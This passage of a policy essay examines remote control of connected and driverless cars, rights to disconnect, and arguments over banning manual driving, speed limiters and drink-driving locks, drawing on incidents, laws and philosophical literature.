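Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake. He has good reason to worry, since an earthquake could bring down the mobile network as well as the traffic lights, and cars that waited too long for an answer in December would then get none.

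### A breakdown and an order

Ordinary cars break down too, but usually one at a time. Suppose each of 100 cars has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking down on a given evening. If the faults are independent, one car breaks down about every ten evenings, and a tow truck can deal with it. If all 100 depend on a server with the same chance of failing, they stop together about once in 1,000 evenings. Each rider's risk is the same in both cases, but when the server fails, everyone calls for help at once and the stopped cars block the roads that rescuers need. The incidents in Wuhan and San Francisco are strong evidence of this kind of dependence.

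These incidents are weaker evidence about freedom. When a server crash stops a car, nobody has decided to strand the passenger, so the crash alone doesn't show domination in Pettit's sense. Waymo's order to park, by contrast, showed that the company can stop every car it runs in a city, though it seems to have used this power sensibly. If Baidu's engineers stopped cars to gather data, they interfered with passengers for the company's purposes, which is much more serious than a server crash.

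### Who can send a command

Public authorities can already direct robotaxis through the operators. Under a California law that has applied since July 2026, emergency officials can tell an operator to keep its cars out of an area, and the operator must pass on the instruction within two minutes. This limited power lets officials keep a street clear for fire engines, for example.

Police have also used manufacturers' systems to stop individual cars. In October 2009, armed robbers took a man's Chevrolet Tahoe in Visalia, California. OnStar, General Motors' connected-car service, found the car and then reduced its engine power at the officers' request. The suspect ran off and was soon arrested. The owner wanted the car stopped, but the technology would work just as well against his wishes, so the safeguards lie in the company's procedures and the law.

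In 2025, Oslo's public transport company Ruter tested how much control a manufacturer has over its vehicles. It drove two electric buses, a new one from the Chinese company Yutong and an older one from the Dutch company VDL, into a mine where outside signals couldn't interfere with the tests. Ruter found that Yutong could access its bus over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults. This access included the control system for the battery and power supply, so in theory Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable, though it couldn't steer the bus remotely. The VDL bus couldn't receive updates over the network at all.

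Ruter found no sign that Yutong had misused its access, and Yutong said that it followed the law. The test showed what Yutong could do, which is still worth knowing before a city buys hundreds of buses. Ruter could disconnect the bus by removing its SIM card, and a driver could still drive it. This would not work for a driverless bus that needed remote assistance. Ruter also planned to delay incoming signals so that its staff could inspect updates before they reached the bus. That might suit driverless fleets better, although someone would have to let urgent safety fixes through quickly.

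Lenders have gone further than testing. In 2014, Michael Corkery and Jessica Silver-Greenberg reported in the New York Times that about two million American cars had devices that let lenders prevent them from starting. Mary Bolender, a mother in Las Vegas, needed to take her feverish daughter to the hospital, but her van wouldn't start because she was three days behind on a payment, and she had to pay more than $389 before she could use it again. Lenders said the devices let them lend to people with bad credit, who might otherwise get no car. That benefit doesn't explain why the lock had no exception for an emergency.

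A driverless car would give lenders still more power, because they could repossess it remotely instead of only disabling it. In a patent application published in 2023, Ford described a car that could drive itself away from an owner who had stopped paying. Ford said it had no plans to build this.

Unauthorized people can also gain access to these systems. In 2010, a man who had lost his job at a car dealer in Austin, Texas, used a former colleague's password to log in to the dealer's payment-enforcement system. More than 100 customers found that their cars wouldn't start or that their horns wouldn't stop honking. They had done nothing wrong, and many presumably didn't know anyone could do this to their cars.

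Other intruders have taken control of cars without a lender's device. In 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep over the internet and cut power to the wheels while a journalist, who had agreed to the test, was driving it on a motorway. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In 2024, another group found a weakness in Kia's website that let them locate, unlock and start many cars using only the number plate. The attack worked even if the owner had no active subscription to Kia's connected services, so cancelling a subscription doesn't necessarily disconnect a car. Kia fixed the weakness and said it had found no malicious use.

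These were demonstrations by researchers, and they fall far short of the attack McBride imagined in The Conversation, in which a hacker crashes 30,000 cars into each other. But they show that a command channel can be used by people to whom neither the owner nor the manufacturer meant to give access.

Someone who knows the victim can do harm without any technical skill. In 2023, Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times on a woman in Louisiana who had fled a husband she described as abusive and then discovered that he could track her Mercedes through its app. She was making the payments, and a court had given her sole use of the car. But his name was on the loan and the title, so Mercedes treated him as the customer and wouldn't remove his access. She had a mechanic disconnect the car, which also disabled its navigation and emergency call button.

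Her case is the best argument for a right to disconnect. She had a steering wheel, so she could still drive, and she knew exactly whom she wanted to keep out. She needed a way to remove that one person's access. Because she couldn't get it, she also had to give up the emergency button, when she might have needed it more than most drivers.

### What Tesla's owners lose by opting out

Tesla's customer privacy notice says that owners who no longer want the company to collect data from their car can ask it to deactivate the car's connection. They then lose over-the-air software updates, remote services and the phone app. They also lose functions inside the car, including location search, internet radio, voice commands and the web browser.

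The notice adds that Tesla won't be able to warn these owners of problems in real time, and that this may lead to "reduced functionality, serious damage, or inoperability". Part of this is unavoidable, since a company can't send a warning to a car it can't reach. But owners needn't also lose functions that could run inside the car. A driver who asks her car to turn up the heating, for example, shouldn't need a distant server. When a manufacturer moves such functions to its servers, owners lose more by disconnecting, even if the manufacturer doesn't intend to trap them.

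Tesla lets owners choose, but an owner who must give up so much to stop sending data will probably stay connected, and her decision is weak evidence that she is happy with the arrangement. A fairer notice would list separately what can't work without a connection, what the manufacturer has chosen to run over it, and which outsiders could still reach the car.

### The German Ethics Commission on central control

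The German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving considered what would happen if every car were connected. The commission, chaired by former Federal Constitutional Court judge Udo Di Fabio, published 20 ethical rules in June 2017.

The commission's thirteenth rule concerns fully connecting all motor vehicles and controlling them centrally, similar to trains and aircraft. The commission said nobody could yet tell how far this would be possible and sensible, given the dangers. It called such a system "ethically questionable" to the extent that it can't reliably rule out "total surveillance of road users" and manipulation of the vehicles.

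A government could answer this objection by proving that its system prevents surveillance and manipulation, so the objection does not amount to a ban. But that would be very hard to prove for a network of tens of millions of cars. The Jeep and Kia cases show that manufacturers can overlook serious weaknesses even in their own products, and a central system would contain equipment from many manufacturers.

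The commission was just as cautious about making people use such cars. Under its sixth rule, introducing more automated vehicles may be a moral duty if they reduce harm. But the commission found it questionable to require people by law to use fully automated transport, or to leave them no practical way to avoid it, if this makes them submit to technological imperatives. It worried about reducing a person to "a mere network element". The rule goes beyond a right to disconnect one's own car, because it also protects people who don't want an automated car at all.

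Another rule lets owners and users decide whether others may receive and use their vehicle's data. Under the nineteenth rule, a car in an emergency must reach a safe condition without human help. The Wuhan stoppage shows why this has to mean more than stopping, since a car that stops itself in the middle lane of a ring road has hardly made its passenger safe.

The rules were advice to the government. Germany's 2021 law adopted some similar ideas, but it only protects passengers if the connection is interrupted and does not give them the power to disconnect the car themselves.

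### Laws that let people disconnect

California passed SB 1394 in 2024 mainly to help people like the woman in Louisiana. A driver who can prove that she legally possesses a car, for instance with a court order giving her sole use of it, can ask the manufacturer to end another person's remote access. The manufacturer generally has two business days to do so. The law also provides for a control inside the car that turns off remote access to its location without the account holder's password. This control matters most in an emergency, when two days could be too long.

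The law took effect in January 2025 but phases in some of its duties, so a driver's car may not have such a control yet. Ending an abuser's access under the law doesn't necessarily end the manufacturer's. The law doesn't help robotaxi passengers, because they don't possess the car and can't decide who else has an account.

American regulators have used consumer law for a similar purpose. In January 2026, the Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against General Motors, which it had accused of collecting and selling drivers' location and behaviour data without proper consent. GM must let customers turn off the collection of precise location data if their car's technology allows it. Customers can withhold this data and keep the car's other connected functions, but the order applies only to GM.

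The Swiss canton of Geneva has gone much further in principle. In June 2023, about 94% of voters approved a constitutional amendment that gives everyone a right to "digital integrity", which includes a right to an offline life. A second canton, Neuchâtel, approved a right to digital integrity the following year.

A constitutional right of this kind mainly binds public authorities, so it is most useful to someone who wants to fill in a tax return on paper or speak to an official at a counter. It doesn't by itself force a carmaker to install a switch that disconnects the car, and federal law governs which vehicles may use Swiss roads. That law also requires an operator to monitor driverless vehicles, so a Geneva resident could hardly use her right to an offline life to ride in one that is disconnected from the network.

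She might have a better claim if an automated service replaced an ordinary one. If the canton ended a bus route and told residents to book a driverless shuttle through an app, people without a smartphone could argue that they must be able to book by telephone or board at a stop and pay in cash. Passengers could then use the connected shuttle without having to be connected themselves. For people who can't drive, this option may matter more than a switch that makes the shuttle stop. It is uncertain how far courts would enforce such a claim, because the text is short and leaves a lot to later laws and judgments.

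### What owners would miss

Safety repairs are a strong reason to keep cars connected. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to change how Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, checked that drivers were paying attention. Tesla could send the change over the network. An owner who had disconnected her car would have had to arrange the update another way, and many people never respond to recall notices. An owner's choice to go without the repair also affects other road users, who benefit from it too.

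This argument supports regular updates more than a permanent connection. After the Jeep demonstration, Fiat Chrysler sent owners a USB stick with the corrected software. A regulator could let people disconnect provided they have safety updates installed within a set time, much as many countries require periodic inspections. Waiting for an update would be harder to accept for a robotaxi, because a fault in its software could affect thousands of trips before the next workshop visit.

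Emergency calls need a connection only at certain moments. New types of car approved in the European Union since 31 March 2018 must have eCall, a system that calls the emergency number 112 and sends the car's location after a serious crash or when an occupant presses a button. In normal use, the system must not allow anyone to track the car. A manufacturer can therefore provide emergency calls without constant surveillance. But the Mercedes owner's experience suggests that if the manufacturer puts everything on one modem, an owner who disconnects may lose the emergency call too.

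Theft recovery is harder to reconcile with a right to disconnect, because a thief could use the same switch. In 2022, Russian soldiers took farm machinery worth about $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, and moved some of it to Chechnya, where it turned out that someone had locked it remotely. A button in the cab that let anyone cut the link would have defeated the remote lock. A manufacturer could ask for proof of ownership first, but the woman in Louisiana would have failed that test because the title was in her husband's name. California's approach is better for people in her position. It accepts a court order as proof and puts the location switch inside the car, so a thief could hide the car's position but wouldn't automatically be able to cancel every remote lock.

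## The case for removing the override: speed limiters, impairment locks and bans on manual driving

A driver's mistake can kill someone who never agreed to the risk. Some philosophers conclude that people should eventually stop driving by hand. Lawmakers have taken smaller steps. The European Union requires new cars to warn or slow drivers who speed, and a US law would require new cars to stop drunk people from driving.

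### Driving by hand as the new drunk driving

Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, don't object to driving today. They accept for the sake of argument that the benefits of car travel justify its present risks. Their argument concerns a future in which driverless cars meet four conditions:

1. People can get them as easily as ordinary cars.
2. They cost about the same.
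3. They serve people's usual purposes about as well and as reliably.
4. They impose less risk of death and injury on others.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. People must not use a means that imposes a significantly higher risk of death and injury on others if another means is equally available, comparably effective and comparably costly.
2. Driving by hand imposes a significantly higher risk on others than travelling in a driverless car.
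3. A driverless car serves the purposes of car travel at least as well.
4. So people who can get a driverless car at a comparable cost must not drive by hand for those purposes.

Bhargava and Berkey defend the first premise by asking what makes drunk driving wrong. They answer that a drunk driver puts others in extra danger when she could find a sober driver or wait, an inconvenience everyone expects her to accept. A person who could take a driverless car would have even less of an excuse, because she could leave whenever she liked.

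They count even a 5 or 10% increase in risk as "significantly higher" if it falls on a large population. They also compare costs person by person. A woman renting a car for a holiday would have to take the driverless one if the price were the same, but a man with an old hatchback could keep driving it if replacing it would cost him much more.

Banning manual driving would deprive some people of a pleasure. Bhargava and Berkey call this loss modest and note that nobody excuses drunk drivers because they enjoy drinking. People could still drive on race tracks and private roads. Crawford would deny that the loss is modest, since he thinks driving develops skills and habits that democracy needs. But he would still have to explain why pedestrians should face extra danger so that drivers can develop them.

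### From a moral duty to a ban

Showing that an act is wrong doesn't show that the state should ban it, so Bhargava and Berkey add a second argument, based on compulsory vaccination. A person who refuses a vaccine can infect others, and some very contagious diseases die out only if more than 90 to 95% of people are immune. Defenders of compulsory vaccination therefore argue that the state may require it to protect others.

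Driverless cars might also protect people better as they become more common, because they could coordinate with each other. Bhargava and Berkey cite estimates that they would save 1,100 lives a year in the United States if they made up 10% of cars, 9,600 at 50%, and 21,700 at 90%. Each extra percentage point would save about 210 lives a year between 10% and 50%, and about 300 between 50% and 90%. If these forecasts are roughly right, people who keep driving by hand also reduce the protection that everyone else gets.

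Bhargava and Berkey think a ban on new manual cars would be easier to justify than compulsory vaccination. A vaccine is injected into the body and carries a small risk of its own, whereas a driverless car would only reduce a risk that its passengers already face.

However, the comparison also leaves out that a nurse has no further power over someone after an injection, whereas a passenger in a connected car depends on its operator on every trip. Some of the predicted safety gains come from cars communicating with each other, so a ban on manual driving justified by those gains would push people into connected cars in particular.

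Bhargava and Berkey oppose an immediate ban on manual driving because it would leave people who couldn't afford a new car with no way to get to work. Governments could first offer tax credits, tax manual cars or buy them back. Once driverless cars met the four conditions, the state could ban the production and sale of new manual cars for public roads but let people keep driving used ones for a time.

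Regulators already raise safety standards as technology improves. Few cars had turn signals before the 1940s, but nobody would now let a company sell a car without them, according to a legal commentary on Verdict (2016). But turn signals take nothing away from the driver, so they are a weaker precedent for a rule that removes the steering wheel.

Bhargava and Berkey also think manufacturers shouldn't offer a manual mode for pleasure, since competition might then force every company to offer one. They allow an override when the car detects that it is on a race track, off-road or on a construction site. But if a car drove into a construction zone because it hadn't detected the zone, as three Waymo cars may have done on Route 101, it wouldn't unlock the controls.

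### How drivers might lose the wheel without a ban

Sparrow and Howard (2017) argue in *When human beings are like drunk robots* that it would be unethical to sell driverless cars that are more dangerous than human drivers. Once the cars pose less risk to third parties than human drivers do, they argue, a person who takes the wheel becomes "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot", and manual driving should be illegal.

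They also describe how the law might change. A pedestrian could sue a driver who took the wheel of a car that would have driven itself more safely. Victims could sue manufacturers for offering manual control at all. Even without a ban, insurers might charge less for cars without manual controls, and manufacturers could save money by leaving the controls out.

Regulators may make that last step easier. In June 2026, the US Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. The government presented the proposal as deregulation, but the freedom it gives companies could leave passengers without manual control.

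Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, also favour keeping manually driven cars out of regular traffic once driverless cars are significantly safer. They use a thought experiment about a hand grenade to argue that the risks of traffic are not negligible and that people don't accept such risks without some compensation. They also propose a way to reconcile a ban with many people's fondness for driving. But they set aside whether passengers should be able to take control in an emergency, when an override might matter most.

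### What the crash data show

Bhargava and Berkey's argument applies only to Level 5 cars, which could drive anywhere a person could. No company sells one. Sparrow and Howard think a Level 4 car would be enough if it could handle cities and ordinary paved roads.

By either standard, the first three conditions don't yet hold for most people. Someone living where no robotaxi operates can't replace her car with one. Even inside a service area, a ride can easily cost more than driving a car she already owns. Waymo has withdrawn from freeways, which has made some trips slower. *Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride* (Hively, 2026) reports that some robotaxi riders have experienced sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes.

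The fourth condition has much better support. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles of driverless Waymo trips with human driving in the same cities. They found that Waymo had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death, with an uncertainty range of 39 to 99%. If the central figure is right, human drivers had such crashes at nearly seven times Waymo's rate. At the low end of the range, the human rate was about 1.6 times Waymo's, which still easily exceeds Bhargava and Berkey's threshold.

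Insurance claims come closer to measuring the risk to others. Waymo's cars had two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, while Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) used records from the reinsurer Swiss Re to estimate that human drivers would have caused 26 over the same distance.

Waymo employees worked on both studies, so outside confirmation would be valuable. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), at the University of Central Florida, compared records of about 2,100 crashes involving automated vehicles with about 35,000 involving human drivers. The automated vehicles did better in most comparable situations, but their odds of a crash were about five times those of human drivers at dawn or dusk and twice as high when turning. The study is independent of the robotaxi companies, but it covers older systems and is based on crash records, not miles driven, so it can't show how often a current robotaxi crashes.

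The Waymo comparison also ends in January 2025 and covers surface streets, so it provides little evidence about freeways. Deaths are even rarer than serious injuries. RAND's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Over that distance, the company would probably update its software many times, and a bad update could make every car more dangerous at once.

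Careful drivers may object to a comparison with the average driver. Sparrow and Howard point out that a small share of young or reckless drivers cause most fatal crashes. If a tenth of drivers caused half of all serious crashes, the other nine tenths would cause them at 56% of the average rate. A driverless car at 15% of the average would still be much safer than these drivers, but one at 61%, the cautious end of Waymo's range, would be slightly more dangerous.

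Sparrow and Howard discuss whether driverless cars should have to beat the average driver or the best one. They think governments should generally choose whatever saves the most lives, and they expect engineers to close the gap quickly. If they are right, the careful driver's objection would only delay a ban.

### Would a ban also remove the choice of route?

The danger of human driving doesn't justify ignoring a rider's request to take the bridge, because the software is still driving. Traffic congestion might justify it, but that is a separate argument with its own limits.

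But routes differ in risk. A street past a school at half past eight exposes more children to passing cars than a ring road does. A strict reading of Bhargava and Berkey's first premise could forbid a woman to take the riverside street for its view if the freeway posed 10% less risk to others and got her there just as well. They reject pleasure as an excuse for driving by hand, so they couldn't easily accept it as an excuse for taking the riskier route.

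The absolute difference could be tiny, though. Suppose human drivers kill one other person per 100 million miles and driverless cars kill 0.1. Driving by hand then adds 0.9 deaths over that distance. If the riverside street is 10% more dangerous than the freeway, a driverless car that takes it adds only 0.01. A principle that counts any difference above 5% as significant would rule out many low-risk choices. Measuring the added deaths instead would support a ban on dangerous driving without letting an operator dictate every route.

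The third condition, that a driverless car must serve people's purposes about as well as an ordinary car, even gives riders an argument for keeping some control. If a woman has to avoid her violent former husband's street, a car that might drive down it doesn't meet that condition for her. If lawmakers banned manual driving, she could no longer avoid the street by driving herself, so they would have more reason to guarantee her a say in the route.

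### Europe's speed limiter

A car that enforces the speed limit raises the same question in a milder form, because a person still does the rest of the driving. The European Union has required intelligent speed assistance in new models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024.

The system works out the speed limit from map data, a camera that reads road signs, or both. When the driver exceeds the limit, it may show a warning and then add a sound or vibration, push the accelerator pedal gently back against the driver's foot, or reduce engine power, depending on which response the manufacturer has chosen. In every version, the driver must still be able to go faster, for instance by pressing the pedal harder. The driver can also switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

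This design allows for errors in how the car detects the speed limit. A camera can read the sign on a slip road as the motorway's limit, and a map may still show roadworks that ended last week. A car that slowed to 50 km/h on the motorway for either reason could cause a crash if its driver couldn't override it.

Drivers can also override the system when it is right. In British trials, 79 people drove cars with an overridable speed limiter for several months. The limiter sharply reduced extreme speeding and made speeds more uniform, according to Lai and Carsten (2012). But drivers tended to override it on the roads where it was most needed, and the people who stood to benefit most overrode it more.

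A trial in Ghent, Belgium, fitted 34 cars and three buses with an accelerator that resisted speeding. Vlassenroot and colleagues (2007) found less speeding overall, but much remained, especially in zones with low limits. Some drivers sped more than before. Others, who had rarely sped, began accelerating faster and driving exactly at the limit instead of below it, so their average speed rose.

New York City had better compliance when it put speed limiters on 50 of its own vehicles in 2022. Drivers could press a button to suspend the limiter for a few seconds, but the city reported that the vehicles stayed within the set speeds 99% of the time. City employees have good reason to obey the limits at work, so private drivers might use the button much more.

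The final report on the British trials (Carsten and colleagues, 2008) estimated that a system that only gave advice would prevent about 3% of injury crashes, one that drivers could override would prevent 12%, and one they couldn't override would prevent 29%. Allowing an override would therefore lose more than half of the possible benefit. These predictions assume that the limiter is set to the right speed, and any crashes caused by a wrong setting would reduce the advantage of the compulsory version.

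Sparrow and Howard ask why people who tolerate speeding rather than require speed limiters would accept a ban on manual driving. They expect the public to think that a limiter makes a car worse and self-driving makes it better. That is plausible for commuters who would like to read, but people who enjoy driving would lose far more from a ban than from a limiter that makes the accelerator pedal push back.

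### A car that won't let a drunk person drive

In January 2019, a driver with almost four times the legal limit of alcohol in his blood killed a Michigan couple and their three children in Kentucky. The mother's sister, Rana Abbas Taylor, became a campaigner, and Congress named a law after the family, according to The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers*. The family's law became section 24220 of the 2021 infrastructure law.

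The section requires the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, to mandate drink-driving technology in new passenger cars. The technology may "passively monitor the performance of a driver" for signs of impairment (quoted in Reason's *All New Cars Could Have Mandatory Surveillance Tech*, 2026), measure the driver's blood alcohol, or do both. If it detects a problem, it must be able to "prevent or limit" the car's operation. "Passively" means the driver doesn't have to do anything special, such as blow into a tube. Cameras might track her eyes, or sensors might sample the air or touch her finger.

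The word "limit" allows for something less than a complete lock. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024) explains that the law also directs the agency to issue a standard only if the standard meets the ordinary legal tests for vehicle safety rules.

*HALT Drunk Driving Law* (2026), a fact sheet from the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimate that the technology would save more than 10,000 lives a year. Saving that many would require the technology in every car, which would take a long time, since the average American car was already more than 11 years old when Sparrow and Howard wrote.

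### The "kill switch"

Critics call the device a "kill switch", a term that combines several claims:

| Claim | What section 24220 says |
|---|---|
| Officials could shut a car down remotely | It creates no such power; software in the car would decide |
| The car would switch itself off on the motorway | It doesn't require this; NHTSA would have to decide what happens in a moving car |
| The car would monitor sober drivers too | Yes, because the technology would be in all new passenger cars |
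| A driver locked out by mistake would have no appeal | It requires no appeal, time limit or human review |
| Insurers or police could get the data | It doesn't address this |

In Blaze Media's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), even an opponent of the law accepts the first two answers. The worry about data is more reasonable. MADD says the technology doesn't rely on collecting or storing driving data, but Mondaq's *The Government Mandated “Kill Switch” Coming To A Vehicle Near You* (2026) notes that the law doesn't specify who could receive information about a driver's impairment. Many new cars already send data to their manufacturers, so a rule would need to require that impairment readings stay in the car.

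Remote commands from companies are a separate danger. This lock could work without a network, so disconnecting the car wouldn't defeat it. The lack of an appeal is more serious, because it leaves drivers without the control that Pettit thinks people need over any power to interfere with them. A sober nurse whose car won't start at 5 a.m. may have nobody to call and no way to take a second test. An earlier Blaze Media column, *A federal 'kill switch' for your car is coming*, has a misleading headline but makes this complaint correctly.

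An impairment lock could stop sober people from driving. In its February 2026 report to Congress, NHTSA called the error rate of current detectors around the legal limit "unacceptably high", Blaze Media reports. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group for carmakers, warned in 2024 about a false alarm on even one trip in 10,000. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year by NHTSA's estimate, so if every car had the device, that rate would mean about 62,000 false alarms a day.

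An accurate detector can still be wrong about many of the people it stops, because most drivers are sober. Suppose the driver is drunk on one trip in 1,000, and the detector correctly identifies 99.9% of drunk drivers and 99.9% of sober ones. In a million trips, it stops 999 of the 1,000 drunk drivers and 999 of the 999,000 sober ones, so half of the drivers it locks out are sober.

A detector that acted only on clear cases, ignoring readings just above the limit, would make far fewer mistakes and would still have stopped the man who killed the Abbas family. Congress might have to change the law to allow this, since the text refers to the legal limit. Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who has led the opposition, prefers fitting breath-testing locks only to the cars of convicted drunk drivers. This would spare everyone else, but it couldn't prevent a person's first offence.

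### Five years without a rule

NHTSA began gathering information for a standard in January 2024 and missed the deadline that November. The law lets it extend the deadline if it can't write a standard that meets the usual safety tests.

Opponents have tried to cut off funding for the work on impaired-driving technology. In November 2023, the House of Representatives rejected an amendment to do this by 229 votes to 201, according to *Hageman Fights Law That Mandates Government-Controlled 'Kill Switch' In All Cars* (2023), from Harriet Hageman's office. On 22 January 2026, it rejected another from Massie by 268 to 164. NOLN's *Effort to Block Impaired-Driving Tech Fails* (2026) reports that 57 Republicans and 211 Democrats voted against the 2026 amendment. Support for defunding had fallen even though Republicans still controlled the House.

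Opponents did better on 4 June, when the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 27 to approve a transport funding bill with an amendment blocking money for the rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026). The amendment can't become law unless the full House and the Senate also agree.

On 24 October, Blaze Media reported that NHTSA still hadn't formally proposed a rule. Carmakers get at least two years to comply with a final rule, so even one issued in December 2026 wouldn't bind them before December 2028. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* rejects warnings on social media that kill switches would arrive in 2027.

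### Should people be able to break the rules?

A driver who faces a fine can still choose to speed, but a car that can't exceed the limit removes that choice. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls this approach "technological management". In *Law, Technology and Society* (2019), he discusses a golf club whose members keep driving carts where they cause damage. The club could appeal to the members' consideration for others, fine them, or use carts that stop at the edge of the protected area. Such carts would protect the grass, but members could no longer show respect for each other by choosing to stay off it.

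Brownsword worries that a community that does this everywhere will leave its members little room to act rightly for their own reasons. That is a serious concern for a whole society, but it is less persuasive for drunk driving. People have plenty of other chances to be considerate, and a child crossing the road shouldn't have to risk being hit so that drivers can practise self-restraint.

In *Of New Technologies and Old Laws* (2020), Timo Rademacher asks more directly whether people need a right to violate the law. A law that everyone had a right to break would hardly be a law, but a person who is wrong to break a rule may still have good reason to object to a machine that makes breaking it impossible. The police may fine someone for trespassing, for example, but she could reasonably object if they locked her in her home to prevent it.

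Emergencies give people the clearest reasons to break a rule. A woman who has drunk three glasses of wine may need to drive away from a wildfire or a violent partner. Many legal systems excuse someone who breaks a rule to prevent a greater harm. A court can consider her reasons afterwards, but an impairment lock would stop her from driving before anyone had heard them.

Emergencies are a much stronger argument against an ignition lock than against a speed limiter. A man taking an injured friend to a hospital 10 km away needs 12 minutes at 50 km/h and about eight and a half at 70. The limiter could delay him by about three and a half minutes, which might occasionally matter, but he still gets there. If his car won't start and no ambulance can reach him, his friend may not get there at all. NHTSA could reduce this danger by relying on the word "limit" in the law, for instance by letting a suspected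 drunk driver travel at 30 km/h with the hazard lights flashing. That would still put others at risk, but less than letting him drive at full speed.

Rules can also be unjust. During the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955 and 1956, Black residents of the Alabama city refused to ride segregated buses and organised car pools instead. Police stopped and ticketed the drivers, and in November 1956 a state court ordered the car pools to end, but people had been able to drive each other to work while they fought the city. If officials had been able to command every car, they could have stopped the car pools by sending the cars a message.

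That example supports limiting official power over where people go. It is a weak defense of drunk drivers or people who speed past schools, since they aren't breaking the law in protest. It is also a reason to treat a device that checks a driver's blood alcohol differently from one that decides which streets she may use.

### What one person ought to do and what everyone must do

During the 2023 debate, Representative Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Florida Democrat, told opponents of the impairment lock, "You don't have a right to engage in potentially fatal behavior." This is a good argument against letting a drunk driver keep his override, but it doesn't address the sober nurse who only wants to go to work.

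It also does not establish that people have no right to drive at all, since all driving is potentially fatal. Kranak (2020), in *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?*, tries and fails to derive such a right from less controversial ones, such as freedom of movement. A passenger in a driverless car can still go where she wants. He has more success weighing the consequences of allowing people to drive, but a right based on consequences could weaken as driverless cars become safer.

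An essay from the Dakota Digital Academy points out that a duty to use a driverless car also needs more support than permission to use one. Good evidence is enough to let people choose a driverless car, but much better evidence is needed before it is wrong for everyone else to keep a conventional one.

Himmelreich (2020) argues in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* that a rule for driverless cars is a collective decision, so knowing what is right for one person doesn't settle what anyone may impose on everyone. Moral philosophers usually ask what an individual has most reason to do, and social scientists ask what people prefer. He wants the debate to consider reasonable disagreement, people's control over their own lives, and whether those who make the rules have legitimate authority.

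Bhargava and Berkey recognise that a duty and a ban need separate arguments, and their comparison with vaccination supplies a reason for the ban but doesn't settle who should impose it. They would have manufacturers withhold the manual mode, but drivers who disagree can't vote out a carmaker's managers. Congress has been muddled about the impairment lock, but it has voted on the lock in public several times, and voters can replace its members.

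Authority can be legitimate without everyone's agreement. Many people dislike speed limits but still have to obey them. Where people reasonably want different things and little harm results, though, Himmelreich's approach favours leaving them some control. He suggests that passengers could set some of a car's driving parameters. One rider might accept a slower trip for a smoother ride, while another might want to arrive as early as the law allows. A legislature could allow these choices and still ban manual driving.
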